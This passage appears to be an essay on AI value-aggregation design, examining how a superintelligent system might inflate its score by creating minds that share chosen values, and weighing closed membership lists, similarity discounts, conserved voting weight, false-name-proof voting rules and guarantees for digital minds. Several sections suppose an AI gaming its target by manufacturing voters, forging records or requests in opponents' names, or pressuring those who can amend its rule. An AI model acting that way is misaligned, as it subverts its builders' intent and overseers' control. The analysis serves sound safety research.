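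Removing the incentive does not rule out such accidents. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, path-specific objectives, in other researchers' simulation of a service that recommends articles. Users in the simulation become more interested in whatever topics they see, so the service can succeed by making their tastes more predictable. The method slowed the change in tastes with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Tastes shifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

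They conclude that the method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They think stability is hard to prove and is most plausible for systems that designers can isolate or that already withstand competing pressures.

It is hard to keep a powerful system's actions from affecting a population. A system that isn't trying to influence votes might test medicines on millions of detailed simulated patients, and if they could suffer, it would have created millions of sentient minds as a by-product. These minds would gain a say if membership were updated to include new minds, but not if it were a closed list.

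The designers must also decide what the system should ignore. Suppose it is considering creating digital workers to run its power stations. If only the list of members is delicate, the workers' labour still counts as a benefit, and the system may make billions of them. If the existence of new minds is delicate, it must plan as though the workers will not be there, so making them looks pointless. But it would then ignore its effects on ordinary births too, and might build a city for 8 billion people while its medicine was raising the population to 10 billion.

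### Minds left without a say

A closed list excludes lamp-lovers, but also future children and any digital minds that people make out of affection or curiosity. Unless the system greatly lengthened human lives, hardly anyone on a list closed today would be alive in 120 years, and the system would be serving people who had almost all died.

Moret objects to a humans-only base because outsiders would count only as far as members care about them, and this objection applies to these minds too. He thinks digital minds would be especially vulnerable. Humans who suffer try to take control of whatever is hurting them, improve their lives or stop having children, so somebody must keep intervening to sustain a suffering human population, whereas a suffering digital population might keep running without intervention. People might also be unsure whether a digital mind was suffering.

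Yudkowsky replies that members who care about outsiders can use their influence to protect them. Writing on Arbital, he uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which participants have limited influence and can concentrate it on the issues that matter most to them. A small minority strongly opposed to hurting animals could then prevail, because most people in a world with superintelligence would gain little from hurting them.

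The strength of this reply depends on how much the other members would gain. Suppose a share p of the members would each spend s units of influence to protect outsiders, and each of the rest would spend g units to be allowed to harm them. The protectors win if

p × s > (1 − p) × g.

If a tenth of the members are protectors, each must care more than nine times as strongly as each opponent to outweigh them. That is plausible when the harm brings only a slight convenience. The protectors would lose in Yudkowsky's example, where he stipulates that the 90 per cent who want to hurt artificial people gain enough to override the minority.

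Here g is the gain from using sentient workers instead of machinery that feels nothing. It could be small even if digital minds were very profitable workers, because a superintelligence might be able to build unfeeling machinery that works just as well. Moret gives a reason to doubt that such machinery would work as well. Pain apparently evolved because it was useful for guiding behaviour, and an AI might also find it useful for controlling its own internal processes.

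Giving weight to strong preferences can also help people who want to do harm. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one version of the parliamentary model. In that version, members bargain knowing that if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen member will become dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of members truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The 1 per cent risk of hell then cancels out the value of heaven, so they can demand all the resources in return for doing no harm. The members who cared most about outsiders might be particularly vulnerable, since others could threaten to create minds that would suffer.

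Yudkowsky's reply works better for descendants whom the listed members want to empower. If the members would want their grandchildren to have an equal say in public decisions, the system should arrange that, even though the grandchildren are not on the list. The system could not exploit this wish by creating lamp-lovers, because its score would still depend on whether the listed members got the kind of successors they wanted. A closed list can therefore give later generations a large role if the original members are generous, but those members' values would limit it.

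Yudkowsky warns that a wider base could make a moral mistake permanent. Moret answers that some chance of harming a being is worse than none. This answer is persuasive for animals, which already exist in limited numbers. It is less persuasive for minds that a system can manufacture, because wrongly admitting 8 trillion lamp-lovers would leave everyone else with almost no influence. A closed list is safer against takeover in the case of such minds, but any that do come to exist would depend on the members' goodwill.

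### Settling the rule before launch

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that an uninfluenceable process requires much to "be sorted out rigorously in advance". They note that even "asking a parent" needs definitions of "asking" and "parent". A closed list would need definitions of "alive", "human" and "the same person", and a counterfactual base would need one of "switched on". If the builders defined humans by their living bodies, uploads already running on the closing date would have no say, and people who noticed the mistake a year later might be unable to correct it.

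The builders could keep the power to amend the rule, but the system would then have a reason to influence whoever held that power. They could instead keep only the power to add people who were overlooked on the closing date, which would exclude children born after that date and digital minds known to have been created after it. But records are the evidence of a digital mind's age, and a system that could forge them might pass off its own creations as minds the builders had missed.

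## Changing how much newcomers count

A closed list of whose values count excludes minds that an AI creates to change the values it serves, but it also excludes people who haven't been born yet. Builders who want to include new minds could instead change how much weight those minds carry, so that creating more of them adds little or no influence.

### Discounts for similarity

Readers of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* suggested several ways to discount Dr. Evil's trillion copies. A reader called Blueberry at first proposed weighting people by their hours of unique experience. If someone has lived for 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, and his clone has had one hour of different experience, the clone would count as 1/300,000 of a person.

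Blueberry saw that enough clones could still outweigh humanity, and thought ten trillion with one unique hour each would be enough. Under the rule, they would equal only about 33 million people, and matching 8 billion people would take 2.4 quadrillion clones. But a system could also give each mind more hours. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than human brains. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would experience 300,000 hours in 12.5 days, so eight trillion fast lamp-lovers could each count as a full person by then.

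Blueberry then proposed looking at values instead. The first mind with a given goal would count in full, the next with the same goal would count for a tenth, the one after that for a hundredth, and so on. However many there were, their combined weight could never exceed

1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + … = 10/9

of one person's. Dr. Evil would gain almost nothing from his copies, and changing what they want would defeat his purpose, because he makes them to get his own way.

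If a system only needs a high score, it doesn't matter what its new minds want. It could make one mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist, another that wants at least fifteen, and so on until it had eight trillion minds. The universe has enough stars to satisfy them all, and because no two want the same thing, each counts in full.

A system that creates minds for their votes needs them to agree about only one thing. The telescope-builder could make minds that all want telescopes on the Moon but have different tastes in music, food and company. A discount that applies only to minds with identical sets of values wouldn't affect them.

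Another reader, Alexandros, proposed weighting each mind by how far it diverges from the minds already scanned, so that all the Dr. Evils would form a cluster with little more than one vote. A system could get around this too, by giving each of eight trillion minds a thousand random yes-or-no tastes. Almost certainly, no two of those minds would agree on more than 700. Humans, who nearly all want food, company and freedom from pain, might look much more alike than that, so the rule could give a manufactured mind more weight than a person. One reader objected that even among humans, measures of difference would favour the insane over people from homogeneous cultures. Another asked whether identical twins who grew up together should count for less than two strangers.

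The builders could apply the tenfold discount to each goal separately, so that all the votes for telescopes together counted as at most 10/9 of a vote. But this would put the same limit on every human majority. If one person wanted telescopes and 8 billion did not, the lone supporter would have about 47 per cent of the weight. A reader called Tiiba compared Alexandros's proposal to an election with one vote per party, in which a fringe group would have nearly as much influence as the Democrats.

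Someone also has to choose the measure of similarity. One reader suggested first running CEV on a small group of moral philosophers and using the result to decide how to weight everyone else, since the philosophers would only have to judge what was fair. Another reader asked who would choose the philosophers.

### Taking a new mind's weight from its maker

A commenter on the same story recalled an older trick. Three people are about to share a pie equally when one of them, Zaire, divides himself in two. There are now four claimants, so each half gets a quarter of the pie. When the halves merge again, Zaire has half the pie.

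Zaire would gain nothing if his two halves had to divide his original third between them. Shulman and Bostrom mention a similar rule for elections. They expect constitutions would have to change if people could make exact duplicates of themselves, so that elections weren't decided by who could afford the most voting clones. One possible change is to make creators share their voting power with their copies.

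They apply this idea only to duplicates, but it could be extended to every created mind. The total weight would stay as it was at launch, and a new mind could get weight only from whoever made it. The system has no weight of its own to give, so any lamp-lovers it made on its own initiative would have zero weight, and even eight trillion of them could not raise a weighted average or win a vote.

Conserved weight would also protect members from one another. The 60 per cent of humans who want to settle other planets could no longer outweigh their opponents further by adding 24 billion minds that agree with them. The newcomers' weight would have to come from the settlers, so the two sides would stay at 60 and 40 per cent.

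Minds made at a member's request are a harder test. Suppose Alice, whose satisfaction is 0.50, asks the system for digital companions that are completely satisfied and split her weight equally with her. The table leaves out the small amount of resources the companions need.

| Companions | Alice's weight | Companions' combined weight | Average satisfaction, by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
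| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

The system's score rises when weight moves from someone who is hard to satisfy to minds that are easy to satisfy, so it has a reason to make companions irresistible. If every human accepted nine, the companions would hold 90 per cent of the weight. But the system would have to persuade people one at a time, and anyone who refused would keep a full share. The builders could also require that a member would still want the companions after extrapolation, knowing how much of her influence they would take. This would apply Moret's safeguard to each person separately.

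The rule has odd results for ordinary families. Suppose that when parents die, their remaining weight passes to their children. One couple's only child would then have a weight of 2, while each of another couple's eight children would have 0.25. This is hard to reconcile with a principle Shulman and Bostrom discuss, that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status however they came into existence.

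Bostrom and Shulman point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that equal moral status need not mean equal treatment. They suggest that a society might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, partly to reduce the incentive to make them. That reason applies to copies made by a manufacturer, but hardly to a child born into a large family.

The rule also depends on knowing who made each mind. A company has no weight of its own, so its 20 billion digital workers would have to get their weight from the people who own or run it. If there are a thousand such people, the workers could hold at most a thousand units of weight, out of a total of 8 billion. A mistake about who made a mind cannot increase the total, but it can take weight from the wrong person. A system could weaken its opponents by making minds and forging requests for them in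 its opponents' names.

### Voting under false names

Computer networks have a related problem, because one participant can pretend to be many. A peer-to-peer network, for example, may store copies of a file on several strangers' computers so that no single faulty machine can destroy it. If one machine poses as all of them, the extra copies don't protect the file. Douceur (2002) named this trick in *The Sybil Attack* and examined whether a network could prevent it by testing its members.

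A network might give every member a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve. An attacker with a hundred times the resources of the weakest honest member could still pass for a hundred members. If the network tests members at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer and pass for any number of members. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't help, because a large enough group of attackers can vouch for as many false identities as it likes. Douceur concludes that a large network needs a trusted central authority to ensure that each identity belongs to a different participant. Without one, participants would need nearly equal resources and would have to coordinate all their tests, which he considers unrealistic.

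Without such an authority, designers can look for a voting rule that makes extra votes useless. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified every rule that treats all options alike and never lets a voter gain by casting extra votes or by staying away. With two options, every such rule works as follows:

- With some fixed probability, which may be zero, it ignores the votes and picks an option at random.
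- Otherwise, if all the voters prefer the same option, it picks that option.
- If the voters disagree, or nobody votes, it flips a fair coin.

A second vote is useless under these rules. If a voter wants option A and everyone else agrees, her first vote is enough for A to win. If anyone disagrees, more votes for A can't make the vote unanimous.

The drawback is that the outcome hardly depends on what most people want. If 8 billion people prefer A and one person prefers B, each option has an even chance. With more than two options, the rule compares only two, drawn at random. Even an option that every voter ranks first can win only if it is drawn, so with n options its chance of winning is at most 2/n, or 20 per cent when there are ten.

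If an AI system used such a rule to combine its members' volitions, it might gain a great deal by creating one mind, but nothing more by creating others. Suppose all 8 billion humans oppose the telescopes, and the rule never ignores the votes. One created mind that wants telescopes would raise the project's chance from zero to one half, and another eight trillion would add nothing. Conitzer's result covers voters who vote more than once, but the telescope-builder starts with no vote, so its first created mind gives it new influence. The system's builders could replace the coin toss with a rule that nothing changes unless everyone agrees. That rule would no longer treat the options alike, and one created mind could block a change that every human wanted.

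Wagman and Conitzer (2008) note in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that such results assume extra votes cost nothing. They found that if each extra vote has a cost, the best rule for two options picks the majority's choice with a probability that approaches 1 as the population grows. If groups of voters can share the cost, the probability stays relatively low. A system that controls most of the world's resources is more like such a group than like a single voter on a small budget. It also has far more to gain, since a majority made up of minds that cost little to create would let it direct everyone else's resources.

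Designers can also make false identities harder to create. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* considers elections that prevent some false votes, but not all, with methods such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep automated programs out of websites.

Requiring proof that a real mind is behind each vote would not keep out created minds, and neither would AItopia's register of residents. Even a perfect version of Douceur's central authority would certify all eight trillion lamp-lovers. Conitzer's rule limits their influence anyway because it does not depend on who is voting, but using it is morally worse when the voters are real. Ignoring nine of ten accounts wrongs nobody if one person opened all ten, but if ten minds opened them, it means disregarding what nine of those minds want.

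### Protection without a vote

The builders could give created minds no weight in the target but guarantee them decent treatment. For example, they could forbid the system from making minds that suffer, or from deleting a mind that wants to go on living, whatever the members prefer.

Guarantees of continued support could still let newcomers use up everyone else's resources. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Societies would then probably limit how fast people reproduce, because otherwise a few irresponsible parents could bankrupt any welfare system. They might require parents to post a bond that covers a child's needs, or issue permits under a quota. An AI system could similarly be required to set aside resources, with the members' permission, before it made anyone.

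Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing rules for digital minds by asking whether people would accept the same rules for humans with similar abilities. Limits on the votes of mass-produced minds may pass this test, since a society of humans who could clone themselves would need such limits too. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively say that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds.

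Shulman and Bostrom find a lasting privilege for humans harder to defend. A theory that derives rights from bargaining might favour humans while they are more powerful, but it would offer them little once digital minds were stronger. Governments already do more for their own citizens than for foreigners, even poorer ones. But people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other humans, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They also consider favouring members of one's own community, but this would not exclude digital minds that work as people's advisers or assistants and may be closer to them than strangers on the other side of the world.

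The main objection to protection without a vote is that it creates a class of subjects with no say in what the system does. Schwitzgebel's *New in Draft: Strange Intelligence* describes an AI person named Shriya who makes a duplicate of herself. He thinks the duplicate should probably get half of Shriya's money and the same legal protection, and says that a stateless and voteless duplicate is "not fully equal" to the original. But he also imagines a rich AI person who makes a million duplicates just in time for an election.

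Delays would give only limited protection, because an AI system with no deadline could wait. Schwitzgebel thinks that even if duplicates had to wait seven years to vote, they could cause political chaos after a few elections. Even if each AI person could duplicate only once a year, the population could grow a thousandfold in a decade.

Having no say would harm some created minds much more than others. A lamp-lover would lose little if the guarantees included a lit lamp, but an upload of a human being would lose as much as any person who lost the vote. One could also withhold a say only from minds made to gain influence.

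Guarantees may also fail unnoticed, because the people who write them may not know what harms a very unfamiliar mind. Bostrom and Shulman warn that digital minds could become an "abused subordinate caste", and recommend that at least the largest AI organizations appoint someone to represent their interests. This representative could report a failing guarantee even if the minds had no weight in the target.

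Designers might also make minds that were content to have no vote. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between this and genetically engineering a child's preferences. Programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. They might also be able to make the mind unified enough that it has no conflicting, suppressed wishes. But in the later paper they doubt that even informed consent reliably protects an AI when someone engineered that consent, or when one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

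Guarantees could also protect humans in a world that mostly served digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to digital minds that turn resources into well-being very efficiently, and giving those minds 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. They think the last option might be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as the first, because digital minds could make the world enormously richer. The worked example has no such growth, so 0.01 per cent of the resources would give each human a satisfaction of only 0.00005. Shulman and Bostrom think such an arrangement would be harder to maintain once digital minds outnumbered humans. Created minds without a vote would face the same difficulty, since they would depend on a promise from a system that served somebody else.
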